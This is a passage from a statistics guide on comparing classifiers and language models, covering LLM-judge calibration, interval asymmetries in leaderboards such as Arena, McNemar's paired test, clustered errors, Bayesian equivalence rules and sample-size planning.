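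| Gemma's lead over Qwen (points, with 95% interval) | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True gap | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Judge's scores, uncorrected | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan–Gladen, one calibration set for both models | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate calibration sets | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, separate calibration sets | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

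Fiedler recommends estimating TPR − FPR separately for each model and reporting the difference with its own interval. A clear difference rules out shared calibration, but shared calibration can mislead even without one. On mathematics, it produced a false winner although the interval for the difference included zero. On biology, PPI++ recovered the right direction but overestimated the gap, so Fiedler advises making a weaker claim when a judge is this poor, whatever the method.

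Calibration error also matters when an analyst checks one system against a fixed limit. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, test whether a system's failure rate is below a threshold, and make the test stricter when the calibration set is small. In their experiments, this kept false approvals at about the nominal 5%, but the test approved fewer safe systems than it could have if the judge's error rates were known exactly. They also warn against choosing a judge and calibrating it on the same human labels, because the judge that looks best on those labels may do so partly by chance.

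## When one interval is much wider than the other

Even when both intervals are correct, readers can wrongly pick a winner if one interval is much wider than the other and they compare only one end of each. Suppose classifier A makes 100 errors on 5,000 items and classifier B makes 4 errors on 200, so both have an observed error rate of 2%. A's 95% Wilson interval, a type that works well when errors are rare, runs from 1.65% to 2.43%. B's runs from 0.78% to 5.03%, more than five times as wide, because B was tested on far fewer items.

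Analysts who rank the classifiers by the upper end of the interval, the worst plausible error rate, put A first, while those who rank them by the lower end, the best plausible error rate, put B first. Both rankings use the same correct intervals, and the data contain no evidence that the classifiers differ in accuracy.

The observed error rates hardly affect these rankings. If B had made only one error, giving it a quarter of A's observed rate, its upper end would be 2.8% and A would still rank first by upper end. If B had made six errors, an observed rate of 3%, its lower end would be 1.4% and B would still rank first by lower end.

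Suppose both classifiers have a true error rate of 2% and the analysts repeat the whole test many times. Ranking by the upper end of the interval puts A first in about 98% of the tests, and ranking by the lower end puts B first in about 91%. Most false winners don't win again when someone repeats the test, but these usually would, so a reader could easily mistake the repeated result for confirmation.

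### Ranking by the cautious end

Ranking by the upper end can still be sensible for making a decision. Suppose a buyer needs a classifier with a true error rate under 3% and accepts one only if its whole interval lies below that limit. The buyer would accept A but not B. The table gives the chance of acceptance for test sets of different sizes, calculated from Wilson intervals and binomial probabilities.

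| Items in the test set | Most errors a classifier can make and still pass | Chance of passing at a true error rate of 3% | Chance of passing at a true error rate of 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 2% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 19 | 2% | 47% |
| 5,000 | 126 | 2% | over 99% |

A classifier right at the limit rarely passes, whatever the size of the test, so the buyer is unlikely to accept a bad one. But a classifier that comfortably meets the requirement will usually fail if its test set is small. In about 91% of tests like the one above, A would pass and B would fail, although they are equally accurate.

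The rule is reasonable when choosing a classifier that exceeds the limit would do much more harm than turning down a good one, and when the buyer has to choose before anyone can do more testing. It is harder to justify when there is no limit and every error does the same harm. The expected harm then depends only on the expected error rate, so a wide interval is not in itself a reason to avoid a classifier.

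Either way, B's failure shows only that its test was too small. If B kept making errors on 2% of items, the upper end of its interval would drop below 3% after about 1,120 items, and B would pass without becoming any more accurate. The buyer has enough evidence to accept A but not enough to accept B. This does not mean A makes fewer errors.

Ranking by the optimistic end also has a use in choosing what to test next. B's true error rate could be as low as 0.78%, so further testing of B might uncover a much better classifier. Upper confidence bound methods, which divide trials among several options, use this kind of ranking. But if the ranking is used to name a winner, it favours whichever classifier has been tested least.

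### Arena's rank spread

Until November 2025, the language-model leaderboard Arena ranked models by the upper, more favorable end of their score intervals. The scores come from votes in which people choose between two models' answers. Each model's published rank was its best possible rank, which is only one end of the range of ranks that Arena shows today. When LMArena, as the site was then called, replaced this rule, it acknowledged that the rule had given high ranks to models with very uncertain scores, such as newly added models.

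Cherry AI's *Model Leaderboard*, an automatic copy of the June 2025 rankings, shows the old rule in use. At least four models with scores from 1422 to 1428 shared third place, because only two models had intervals entirely above theirs. In July 2025, a new way of weighting votes widened the intervals, and LMArena told readers to expect more ties as a result, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*.

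Arena now sorts models by score and lists each model's full range of ranks, called the rank spread. On 18 November 2026, two neighbouring models had the same score but very different numbers of votes.

| Model | Score | Votes | Rank by score | Best possible rank | Worst possible rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI model | 1485 ± 4 | 43,925 | 23 | 13 | 34 |
| Moonshot model | 1485 ± 10 | 3,995 | 24 | 9 | 50 |

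The top of the OpenAI model's interval is 1489, and 12 models have intervals entirely above that. The top of the Moonshot model's interval is 1495, and only eight models have intervals entirely above that, so its best possible rank is four places higher than the OpenAI model's. Its worst possible rank is 16 places lower, because 49 models have intervals that reach above the bottom of its interval, compared with 33 for the OpenAI model.

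Under the old rule, the Moonshot model would have ranked ninth, ahead of three models with higher scores, and the OpenAI model would have ranked 13th. If Arena had ranked by the worst possible rank instead, the same two scores would have put the OpenAI model 16 places ahead.

With very few votes, a model's rank spread can cover a large part of the leaderboard. In a December 2025 table on LMArena's *Text Arena*, the top-ranked model had 179 votes, a score of 1503 ± 47 and a rank spread from 1 to 38. The spread narrows as a model gets more votes. In May 2026 the site began counting votes from an additional source, which tightens the intervals and makes ranks settle faster, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*.

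Printing both ends of the rank spread removes the bias towards uncertain models, but readers still have to look at both. Arena's summary page for 22 November 2026 shows the leader 7 points ahead of second place, without intervals. The full table from four days earlier shows a rank spread of 1 to 3 for both of the top two models.

The first and fourth models in the full table count as tied because both could rank third, even though their intervals (1516 to 1536 and 1501 to 1513) do not overlap.

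### Comparing two classifiers through a baseline

Analysts sometimes compare two classifiers indirectly by testing each one against a baseline, such as an older system whose accuracy is known almost exactly from years of use. If the first classifier is significantly better than the baseline and the second is not, the first is not necessarily better than the second.

Suppose the baseline is 80% accurate and classifiers C and D each answer 400 questions. C scores 84.5% and D scores 83%. If a classifier's true accuracy were 80%, its score would have a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/400), or 2 points. C's lead over the baseline is 2.25 standard errors (p = 0.02) and D's is 1.5 (p = 0.13), so only C's lead is significant at the 5% level.

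The gap between C and D is 1.5 points, or six answers. If they answered separate sets of questions, the gap's standard error is about 2.6 points, so z is about 0.6 and p is about 0.57. Their Wilson intervals, 80.6% to 87.7% and 79.0% to 86.4%, mostly overlap, but the baseline falls just outside one interval and just inside the other.

Gelman and Stern (2006) describe this mistake in *The Difference Between “Significant” and “Not Significant” is not Itself Statistically Significant*. Even a large change in significance can come from a difference that is well within the noise, so the problem is not only that the 0.05 cutoff is arbitrary.

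The mistake is easy to make when the test has moderate power. *When differences in significance aren't significant differences*, from *Statistics Done Wrong*, gives the example of two equally effective drugs, each with a 50% chance of showing a significant benefit over a placebo. If the two results are independent, exactly one drug will look effective in half of such trials. The same happens if C and D both have a true accuracy of 84% and answer 400 questions each. Exactly one of them significantly beats the baseline in about half of comparisons if they answer separate questions, and in about a third if they answer the same questions and their scores have a correlation of 0.5.

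Test sets of different sizes make the comparison even less reliable. If D had scored the same 83% on 1,000 questions instead of 400, its lead over the baseline would have been 2.4 standard errors, and D would have passed too.

Conversely, two classifiers can have equally significant leads but different accuracies. Scores of 84.5% on 400 questions and 80.45% on 40,000 both give z = 2.25 against the 80% baseline. The scores differ by about 4 points, and this difference is significant in a direct test (z = 2.2, p = 0.03).

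Nieuwenhuis, Forstmann and Wagenmakers (2011), in *Erroneous analyses of interactions in neuroscience*, measured how often researchers make this mistake. They reviewed 513 articles in five leading journals and found 157 in which the researchers had reason to compare two effects. The researchers tested the difference directly in 78 of these and made the error at least once in the other 79.

The reviewers judged that in about a third of the 79 articles the missing test would have been significant, so the conclusion was probably right. They could not tell for the rest. These figures come from neuroscience and may differ in classifier research, but the articles had passed peer review at journals such as Nature and Science.

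An analyst can avoid the error by testing C against D directly. Comparing each classifier with the baseline tests only whether it is better than what people already use.

### Why false differences on small tests look large

A statistically significant gap between two classifiers on a small test set always looks impressive, because a small gap could not have reached significance. If two classifiers both have a true error rate of 10%, and each is tested on its own 200 items, the gap between their measured error rates has a standard error of √(2 × 0.1 × 0.9/200), or 3 points. The gap must therefore be more than about 5.9 points to be significant, which typically means at least 12 errors, such as 14 against 26. One classifier then appears to make about half as many errors as the other, although the two are equally accurate.

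Testing only one of the classifiers on more items helps only a little. If one is tested on 5,000 items and the other still on 200, the threshold is 4.2 points. Testing the first on unlimited items would barely lower it, because almost all the remaining noise comes from the smaller test.

Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, extend this reasoning to real differences that are small. They define the exaggeration ratio as the average size of the significant estimates divided by the true effect. They also calculate how often a significant estimate has the wrong sign, which they call a Type S error. The table shows the results of their method for two classifiers with error rates near 10% and separate test sets.

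| Items per classifier | Smallest significant gap (points) | Average significant gap when the true gap is zero (points) | Power when the true gap is 1 point | Exaggeration ratio for that 1-point gap | Share of its significant results that favour the worse classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5.9 | 7.0 | 6% | 7.1 | 17% |
| 1,000 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 12% | 3.3 | 3% |
| 10,000 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 65% | 1.2 | under 0.1% |

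When the classifiers are equally accurate, the false positive rate is about 5% in every row, so adding items does not make false winners rarer. It does shrink their apparent lead. A typical false winner leads by about 7 points on 200 items, which could easily change which classifier someone buys, but by about 1 point on 10,000 items, which many users would ignore.

Gelman and Carlin's example is a 2007 study based on a survey of 2,972 people. It reported that 56% of the most attractive parents' first children were girls, compared with 48% for other parents. The gap of 8 percentage points had a p-value of 0.015 and a standard error of 3.3 points, so only a gap above about 6.5 points could have been significant.

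Earlier research on birth ratios had mostly found differences of around 1 point or less, and Gelman and Carlin expected any true gap here to be well under 1 point. If the true gap were 1 point, a significant result would overstate it about eightfold on average and would have the wrong sign 19% of the time. If it were 0.3 points, a significant result would overstate it about 25-fold on average and would have the wrong sign roughly 40% of the time.

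These figures depend on the assumed true effect, which Gelman and Carlin say should come from outside the study. Using the observed gap would be circular, because that gap may itself be exaggerated. At 80% power, the exaggeration is only about 12% and the observed gap almost never has the wrong sign. They find that exaggeration becomes a problem when power is below 50%, and wrong signs become a problem when it is below about 10%.

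Researchers disagree about how useful the calculation is. *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool* (2025) notes that Gelman has said it is not a method to use in practice, although the 2014 article recommends it both before and after data collection. The smallest significant gap is less open to dispute, since it depends only on the standard error and the cutoff. If a new version of a classifier is unlikely to be more than 2 points better, and only gaps above 5.9 points are significant, any significant gap will almost certainly be larger than the true gap.

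## Testing the difference on the same items

When two classifiers answer the same items, an analyst can compare their results item by item. This paired comparison removes the noise from hard items that both get wrong, because it counts only the items on which their results differ.

Suppose A and B answer the same 1,000 items. A gets 110 wrong, B gets 90 wrong, and 60 of these errors fall on the same items. The analyst sorts the items into a two-by-two table:

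| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 860 | 30 | 890 |
| A wrong | 50 | 60 | 110 |
| Total | 910 | 90 | 1,000 |

The 860 items that both classifiers get right and the 60 that both get wrong don't affect the gap. The gap of 20 errors comes from the other 80, the discordant items, where A alone is wrong on 50 and B alone on 30. If the true error rates are equal, each discordant item is as likely to count against A as against B, like a fair coin toss. Eighty fair tosses split at least as unevenly as 50 to 30 only about 3% of the time, so the difference is significant at the 5% level.

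An analyst who had only the two scores would not find a significant difference. The simple intervals overlap, running from 9.1% to 12.9% for A and from 7.2% to 10.8% for B. The gap of 2.0 points has a standard error of 1.34 points, so an unpaired test gives z = 1.49 and a p-value of 0.14.

### Four versions of McNemar's test

Quinn McNemar published the paired test in 1947, and analysts now use several versions of it. Let b be the number of items that only A gets wrong (here 50) and c the number that only B gets wrong (here 30).

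The exact version uses the coin-toss probabilities directly. It doubles the chance of 30 or fewer heads in 80 tosses, which gives p = 0.033. The mid-p version subtracts the probability of the observed split, 0.007, and gives p = 0.026. The chi-squared version replaces the coin-toss probabilities with a normal approximation:

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

This comes to 400/80 = 5.0, above the 5% cutoff of 3.84, with p = 0.025. Many textbooks add a continuity correction, which subtracts 1 from the gap between b and c before squaring. That lowers χ² to 4.5 and raises p to 0.034.

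Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated how often each version of the test finds a difference when there is none. They covered 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs and summed the probabilities of all possible results, so the figures contain no simulation noise.

| Version | p-value for a 50 to 30 split | Average false positive rate at a nominal 5% | Highest false positive rate |
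|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | 0.025 | 4.3% | 5.4% |
| Mid-p | 0.026 | 3.5% | 4.95% |
| Exact | 0.033 | 2.0% | 3.7% |
| Chi-squared with continuity correction | 0.034 | 1.9% | 3.6% |

The averages are lower than they would be in typical studies, because many of the scenarios had success rates close to 0% or 100%.

The exact test is too cautious because splits come in whole numbers. With 80 discordant items, the probability of a split of 50 to 30 or more uneven is 3.3%, and for 49 to 31 it is 5.7%. To keep its false positive rate under 5%, the exact test can reject only at 50 to 30 or beyond. The mid-p test also rejects at 49 to 31, so its false positive rate is slightly over 5% for this number of discordant items and under 5% for others.

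This caution reduces power. To detect a 25-point difference 80% of the time, the exact test needed 49 pairs on average, the mid-p test 43 and the chi-squared test 42. Fagerland and colleagues recommend the mid-p test in general, or the chi-squared test if small but frequent breaches of the 5% level are acceptable. They advise against ever using the other two. *TRIAGE*, a review of methods for evaluating medical AI, also notes that the mid-p version is often preferred for small to moderate samples.

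All versions of the test have little power when there are very few discordant items. Even if all of them favour the same classifier, the chi-squared test needs at least four for significance, the mid-p test five and the exact test six.

### Why the two scores are not enough

The test result depends on how many errors the classifiers share. In every row below, A makes 110 errors and B makes 90 on the same 1,000 items. The p-values come from the chi-squared version of the test.

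| Errors on the same items | Only A wrong | Only B wrong | Correlation between the scores | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 80 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| 40 | 70 | 50 | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| 60 | 50 | 30 | 0.56 | 0.025 |
| 80 | 30 | 10 | 0.78 | 0.002 |

If the classifiers share 10 errors, about as many as two unrelated classifiers would share by chance, the paired test leads to the same conclusion as the unpaired one. If they share 80 errors, the same two scores are strong evidence that B is better.

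Ali, Ahmed and Azim (2026), in *Medical Specialty Prediction from Bangla Patient Narratives*, asked models to match 546 patients' descriptions of their symptoms to one of five medical specialties. Gemini 3.6 Flash was right 90.3% of the time (Wilson interval 87.5% to 92.5%) and Grok 4.5 was right 88.3% of the time (85.3% to 90.7%). The intervals mostly overlap, and an unpaired test would give a p-value of about 0.28. But there were only 23 descriptions where one model was right and the other was wrong, and Gemini was right on 17 of them. The exact McNemar test, which uses only those 23, gives p = 0.035.

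Ali and colleagues did not conclude that Gemini was better, because they had tested four pairs of models and correcting for this raised the p-value to 0.104. They used the exact test when there were fewer than 25 discordant items and the continuity-corrected test otherwise. Fagerland and colleagues advise against both. The mid-p test gives a p-value of 0.023 for this pair, or 0.068 after the same correction, so the conclusion would not change.

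### An interval for the difference

A p-value does not show how large the difference is. The simple paired interval is the observed gap ± 1.96 standard errors, where

SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

For A and B, this gives a standard error of 0.89 points, compared with 1.34 points unpaired. The interval for the gap is 0.25 to 3.75 points. This interval fails when the counts are small, as the Wald interval for a single error rate does. If the classifiers never disagree, the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 0 to 0.

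Newcombe (1998), in *Improved Confidence Intervals for the Difference Between Binomial Proportions*, compared ten interval methods on 9,100 combinations of sample size and true rates, with 10 to 100 pairs each. The simple paired interval averaged only 85% coverage, and in the worst case it almost never contained the true difference. An interval based on the exact test did worse, averaging 78%, because it treats the observed number of discordant items as fixed, although another sample would have produced a different number. For example, if 14 of 50 items are discordant and all favour the same classifier, the interval's upper end is 28 points, the same as the observed gap.

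Newcombe recommends a method that starts from the two Wilson intervals. Let l be the distance from A's error rate down to the lower end of its interval, and u the distance from B's error rate up to the upper end of its interval. The lower end of the interval for the gap is

gap − √(l² − 2φlu + u²)

where φ is the correlation between the two classifiers' errors, reduced slightly to be safe. The upper end uses the opposite distances. In the example l is 1.79 points, u is 1.93 points and φ is 0.55, so the lower end is 0.24 points, and the upper end is 3.80. Average coverage was 96.7% and the lowest was 90.3%. Without the reduction in φ, the lowest was 64%.

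*Equivalence Test and Confidence Interval for the Difference in Proportions* (Tango, 1998) extends Wilson's idea to paired data, testing each candidate value of the true difference with the standard error that value implies. For a candidate of zero, this is the chi-squared version of McNemar's test, so the interval excludes zero whenever that test is significant. For A and B, the interval runs from 0.25 to 3.82 points. If two classifiers agree on all 200 items of a test, it runs from −1.9 to 1.9 points. In Tango's simulations, the coverage of nominal 95% intervals was between 94.3% and 98.4%, while that of the simple paired interval fell as low as 80%.

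With 80 discordant items, the three methods give nearly the same interval, so the choice of method matters mainly for small test sets or classifiers that rarely disagree. Free software computes both of the better intervals, and *paired contrasts*, a guide to the ratesci package for the statistics language R, gives the commands.

The analyst also has to pair the two classifiers' results with each other. Elazmeh, Japkowicz and Matwin (2006), in *Confidence Interval for the Difference in Classification Error*, applied Tango's interval to classifiers but paired each classifier's predictions with the correct labels. The difference then measures only whether that classifier's two kinds of mistake balance out. On one dataset of 699 cases, a decision tree that wrongly rejected 21 cases and wrongly accepted 18 passed their test, while another classifier that made only 15 and 3 of these mistakes failed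 because its mistakes were less balanced.

### Scores that are not simply right or wrong

McNemar's test does not apply to benchmarks that give partial credit or average several answers to each question, but the paired approach still works. The analyst subtracts one classifier's score from the other's on every item and analyses the differences.

A paired permutation test is based on the assumption that the two classifiers are interchangeable, so each difference could equally well have had the opposite sign. Suppose two systems each write six essays, a grader marks them out of 10, and the paired differences are +3, +2, +2, +1, +1 and −1, a total of 8. Of the 2⁶ = 64 ways to assign the signs, eight give a total of at least 8 in either direction, so the p-value is 8/64, or 0.125. With more items, a computer draws several thousand random sign patterns instead of listing them all. For right-or-wrong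 scores, the method gives the same p-value as the exact McNemar test.

The test assumes that differences of either sign are equally likely under the null hypothesis, which is stricter than assuming equal average scores. If one system is slightly better on most items and much worse on a few, the averages can be equal even though the differences are lopsided. With few items, the false positive rate can then differ from 5%.

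The paired bootstrap produces an interval for the gap by redrawing items while keeping both classifiers' scores for each item together. Redrawing each classifier's scores separately would lose the pairing and give the wider, unpaired interval. For Gemini and Grok, Ali and colleagues obtained a 95% interval of 0.4 to 3.9 points from 5,000 redraws, close to the 0.3 to 4.0 points from Tango's method. Like other bootstraps, this one fails when there are very few informative items.

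Miller recommends a formula instead. If dᵢ is the difference on item i and d̄ is the average difference, then

SE(paired) = √(Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² / (n(n − 1)))

For right-or-wrong scores, this is almost identical to the simple paired standard error above. The analyst can also calculate it from the two separate standard errors and the correlation between the scores, using Radean's formula for correlated estimates. Miller therefore asks researchers to publish pairwise differences, their standard errors and the correlations.

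If two models' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and have a correlation of 0.5, the formula shows that pairing halves the variance of the gap between them, from 1/6 to 1/12 per question. Miller uses this example but states that the variance falls by a third.

Repeated answers help paired comparisons more than they help single scores. Suppose two models have the same chance of answering any given question correctly, and this chance is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. With one answer to each of 100 questions, the correlation between their scores is only 1/3, because each model's answers vary randomly and independently, and the standard error of their paired difference is 5.8 points. With ten answers per question, the correlation rises to 5/6 and the standard error falls to 1.8 points. Averaging repeated answers reduces the random variation, and pairing removes the effect of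 shared question difficulty, so in this example the standard error would shrink to zero with unlimited repetition.

### Pairing does not replace clustering

Pairing removes the difficulty that an item poses to both classifiers, but not an advantage that one classifier has on a whole group of items. If A is better on legal passages and B on medical ones, the questions about a legal passage tend to favour A together. A sample that happens to include more legal passages then favours A, even if the two classifiers are equally accurate across the population.

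Suppose A and B are equally accurate and answer 1,000 questions, ten on each of 100 passages, and the differences between their scores have an intraclass correlation of 0.1 within a passage. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, and McNemar's test wrongly finds a significant difference about 16% of the time. At an intraclass correlation of 0.2, the rate is about 24%. Writing more questions about the same passages also raises the rate, to about 42% with 50 questions per passage and a correlation of 0.1.

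Miller's paired and clustered standard error corrects for both kinds of dependence. The analyst adds up the deviations dᵢ − d̄ within each cluster, squares each cluster's total, adds the squares, takes the square root and divides by n:

SE(paired, clustered) = (1/n) × √(Σ over clusters of (Σ in cluster of (dᵢ − d̄))²)

Miller's invented example of two models, Galleon and Dreadnought, shows how clustering can change the result. On MGSM, whose clusters are translations of the same problem, Galleon scores 2.7 points lower than Dreadnought, and their scores have a correlation of 0.37. If the analyst pairs the scores but ignores the clusters, the standard error is about 1.0 point and Dreadnought's lead is significant, with a p-value below 0.01. Accounting for the clusters raises the standard error to 1.7 points. The interval for Galleon's score minus Dreadnought's then runs from −6.1 to +0.7,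 so neither model is clearly better.

The same correction works for the resampling methods. The analyst flips the signs of all the differences in a passage together in a permutation test, and resamples whole passages in a bootstrap.

### What the test guarantees

Pairing improves the chance of finding real differences, but a valid test at the 5% level still gives a significant result in about 5% of comparisons of two equally accurate classifiers.

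An analyst who switches from an unpaired to a paired test on shared items will see more false winners. Suppose A and B both have a true error rate of 10% and disagree on 8% of items. On 1,000 shared items, the unpaired test declares a false winner only about 0.3% of the time because it overstates the noise, while the paired test does so at the intended 5%. But if one classifier is really 2 points better, the paired test detects this about 61% of the time and the unpaired test about 24%.

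False winners also have smaller apparent leads in the paired test, because a gap of about 1.8 points is enough to be significant, compared with 2.6 points in the unpaired test.

The 5% chance of a false winner applies to one planned comparison. Testing many pairs of classifiers, or testing repeatedly as results come in, raises the chance of at least one false winner. The test compares only the two trained classifiers, not the training procedures that Dietterich studied.

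### Estimating the difference instead of testing it

McNemar's test uses only the items on which the classifiers disagree, so a 50 to 30 split gives the same p-value whether the test set has 1,000 items or 100,000. The gap in accuracy is 2 points with 1,000 items but 0.02 points with 100,000, which hardly anyone would notice. Elazmeh and colleagues note that medical statisticians prefer intervals to p-values because an interval is on the same scale as the data and shows both the size of a difference and the precision of the estimate.

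An interval is also more useful when the test finds no significant difference. Ali and colleagues compared a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier that needs much less computation, with XLM-RoBERTa, the best of the four fine-tuned language models in their study. XLM-RoBERTa was right on 38 of the discordant items and the support vector machine on 31 (p = 0.47), so they called the two statistically indistinguishable. The simple paired interval runs from 1.7 points in favour of the support vector machine to 4.3 points in favour of XLM-RoBERTa. A hospital that chose the support vector machine on this evidence could be giving up four points of accuracy.

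Benavoli, Corani and colleagues (2016) argue in *Time for a Change* that machine-learning researchers should abandon significance tests, because researchers want the probability that one classifier is better and a p-value does not provide it. They also argue that no two classifiers are ever exactly equal, so with enough data a test will always reject the null hypothesis, however trivial the difference. In one of their examples, the p-value fell from 0.077 to 0.048 when they used 100 cross-validation results instead of 15, although the difference in accuracy was well under 1 percentage point.

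In their Bayesian alternative, they run ten-fold cross-validation ten times on each dataset, which gives 100 paired differences in accuracy. From these they compute a posterior distribution, which shows how probable each value of the true average difference is given the data. Because the training sets overlap, they make the distribution about 3.5 times as wide as it would be for independent results. They then define a region of practical equivalence, here any difference under 1 point, and calculate three probabilities: that the first classifier is better by more than 1 point, that the second is, and that the difference lies within the region. They accept a conclusion if its probability exceeds 95%, and otherwise make no decision.

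They compared five classifiers in pairs on 54 datasets, 540 comparisons in all.

| Result of the significance test | Comparisons | Bayesian rule finds a practical difference | Bayesian rule finds practical equivalence | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significant | 199 | 142 | 6 | 51 |
| Not significant | 341 | 0 | 74 | 267 |

The Bayesian rule confirmed 71% of the significant differences and reached the opposite conclusion in 3%. It also found 74 practical ties that the significance test could not identify. Forty of these were between two nearly identical versions of one decision tree algorithm.

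We can apply the same rule to a single test set. If we assume no prior preference between the classifiers, the 50 to 30 split gives a probability of about 99% that B is better at all, but only about 87% that it is better by more than 1 point. Under the rule, we therefore make no decision, even though B wins under McNemar's test. The next table uses a normal approximation to show how often each approach would reach each conclusion for two equally accurate classifiers that disagree on 8% of items.

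| Items | McNemar's test declares a winner | Bayesian rule declares a winner | Bayesian rule declares a practical tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5% | 0.6% | 0% |
| 4,000 | 5% | under 0.1% | 43% |
| 10,000 | 5% | under 0.1% | 94% |

With the Bayesian rule, more data makes false winners rarer and eventually shows the tie.

This advantage comes from the region of practical equivalence more than from the Bayesian method. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that, with their prior, the posterior is numerically the same as the distribution used in the ordinary test for cross-validation results. An analyst who prefers confidence intervals can reach similar conclusions by declaring a winner only if the interval lies entirely outside the region. *Comparison of 14 different families of classification algorithms on 115 binary datasets* (2016) describes equivalence tests, in which the null hypothesis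 is that the difference exceeds a threshold of practical irrelevance.

Tango gives an example from a trial comparing chemical and heat treatments for disinfecting contact lenses. Both worked for 43 of 44 patients, and only the heat treatment worked for the other. The original researchers concluded from a p-value of 0.5 that the methods were equivalent. Tango rejects this reasoning as invalid. The equivalence test narrowly supports a weaker claim, that the chemical method is at most 10 percentage points worse (p = 0.044).

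Even if no two classifiers are exactly equal, a valid 5% test still limits errors about which one is better. If the true gap is tiny, the worse classifier will come out as the winner at most about 2.5% of the time.

The Bayesian rule requires someone to choose the region. *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (2016) also uses 1 point, because very small improvements may not help in practice. However, a classifier with a 2% error rate makes twice as many errors as one with a 1% error rate, although they differ by only 1 point. Benavoli and colleagues consider 1 point reasonable for classification but accept that other fields may need a different value. They also admit that a 95% cutoff brings back some of the black-and-white thinking they criticise, and suggest setting it according to how harmful a wrong decision would be. Williams (2026), in *A Review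 of and Best Practices for Comparing Machine Learning Models*, follows them in recommending Bayesian methods and also emphasises paired testing.

A posterior distribution can be too narrow for the same reasons as a confidence interval. In the example with ten questions per passage and an intraclass correlation of 0.2, ignoring the clusters would raise the Bayesian rule's rate of false winners on 1,000 items from 0.6% to about 10%.

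## Choosing the sample size and the smallest difference that matters

The 5% limit on false winners holds only if the analyst fixes the comparison before seeing the results. Analysts who look first can pick the subset of items, the error measure or the grading rule that favours one classifier, and each extra choice adds a chance of a false winner. Writing a short plan beforehand prevents this and lets the analyst check whether the test set is large enough to give a useful answer.

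Suppose a company is deciding whether to replace spam filter A with a newer filter B. Its plan might read:

| Decision | The company's answer |
|---|---|
| Population of items | Mail that its staff will receive, represented by a random sample from the past month |
| Independent unit | A mailing (all copies and variants of one message), with one message sampled from each |
| Main comparison | B's error rate minus A's on the same messages |
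| Smallest difference that matters | 1 percentage point |
| Test | McNemar's paired test at the 5% level, plus an equivalence test with a margin of 1 point |
| Sample size | 8,600 messages |

The company samples one message per mailing because a filter that misclassifies one variant of an advertisement tends to misclassify the others. If it sampled ten per mailing, it would have to multiply the sample size by the design effect.

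The plan should also fix how answers are graded. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) graded the same model answers to a set of math problems using two different rules for extracting the final answer. The measured accuracy was 23.2% with one rule and 56.6% with the other. Vague wording in a plan also leaves room for choices. Singh audited published claims about compressed models, which developers shrink to make them cheaper to run. The audit plan was unclear about which margin to apply, and one reading, which Singh later withdrew, raised the number of claims with too few test items from one to five.

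### Where the smallest difference comes from

The smallest difference that matters should depend on what people will do with the result. If 10 fewer mistakes per 1,000 messages would just repay the cost of switching filters, a gap below 1 percentage point is too small to justify the switch. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives a similar threshold from medicine, where back pain is measured on a 100 mm scale and patients start to feel "slightly better" after a 9 mm improvement.

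Many comparisons have no such threshold. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, a guide for psychologists, suggests using the smallest difference that the study can reliably detect with the resources available. This makes the limits of a small study obvious, because its threshold will be very large. But as Lakens acknowledges, someone else may care about smaller differences.

### The paired sample-size formula

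The number of items depends on the smallest difference δ and on the disagreement rate d, the share of items that exactly one classifier gets right. *McNemar's Test Sample Size Calculator*, an online tool, uses a formula it credits to Connor (1987):

n = [z₁√d + z₂√(d − δ²)]² / δ²

For a two-sided test at the 5% level, z₁ is 1.96. For 80% power, z₂ is 0.84. If the classifiers disagree on 10% of items and the company wants to detect a 1-point gap, the formula gives

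n = [1.96 × √0.1 + 0.84 × √0.0999]² / 0.01² ≈ 7,800

These must be independent items. When δ is much smaller than d, a shorter version gives nearly the same answer:

n ≈ 7.85 × d / δ²

| Disagreement rate | Items to detect a 0.5-point gap | Items to detect a 1-point gap | Items to detect a 2-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15,700 | 3,900 | 980 |
| 10% | 31,400 | 7,800 | 1,960 |
| 20% | 62,800 | 15,700 | 3,900 |

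Detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many items, and doubling the disagreement rate doubles the number needed. For 90% power instead of 80%, the company would need about 10,500 items. *Power and sample size evaluation for the mcnemar test* compares several published versions of the formula, which differ mainly in the variance they assume when the classifiers really differ.

Analysts can also rearrange the formula to find the smallest gap a fixed test set can detect, which is about 2.80 × √(d/n). *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark in twelve languages, does this at the stricter 1% level, where the multiplier is 3.42. Its five best systems disagree on an average of 3.6% of its 322 test items, so the smallest detectable gap is 3.6 points, but the largest gap among them is only 2.8 points. For a single language, with about 26 items, two systems that disagree on a quarter of the items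 would need a gap of 34 points, which is impossible because the gap cannot exceed the disagreement rate. *PolyRoute* therefore does not rank systems by language.

### Estimating the disagreement rate

The analyst has to estimate the disagreement rate before running the test. According to *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study*, this rate lies between the difference in the classifiers' error rates and the disagreement rate they would have if their errors were unrelated. It could be higher only if each classifier tended to succeed where the other failed. For error rates of 10% and 9%, these limits are 1% and 17.2%, and the number of items needed to detect the 1-point difference ranges from about 780 to 13,500.

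Previous results narrow down the disagreement rate. The *power pairedproportions* command in the statistics package Stata accepts the two accuracies and the correlation between the scores in place of that rate. With the same error rates and a correlation of 0.5, the disagreement rate is 8.6% and the company would need about 6,800 items.

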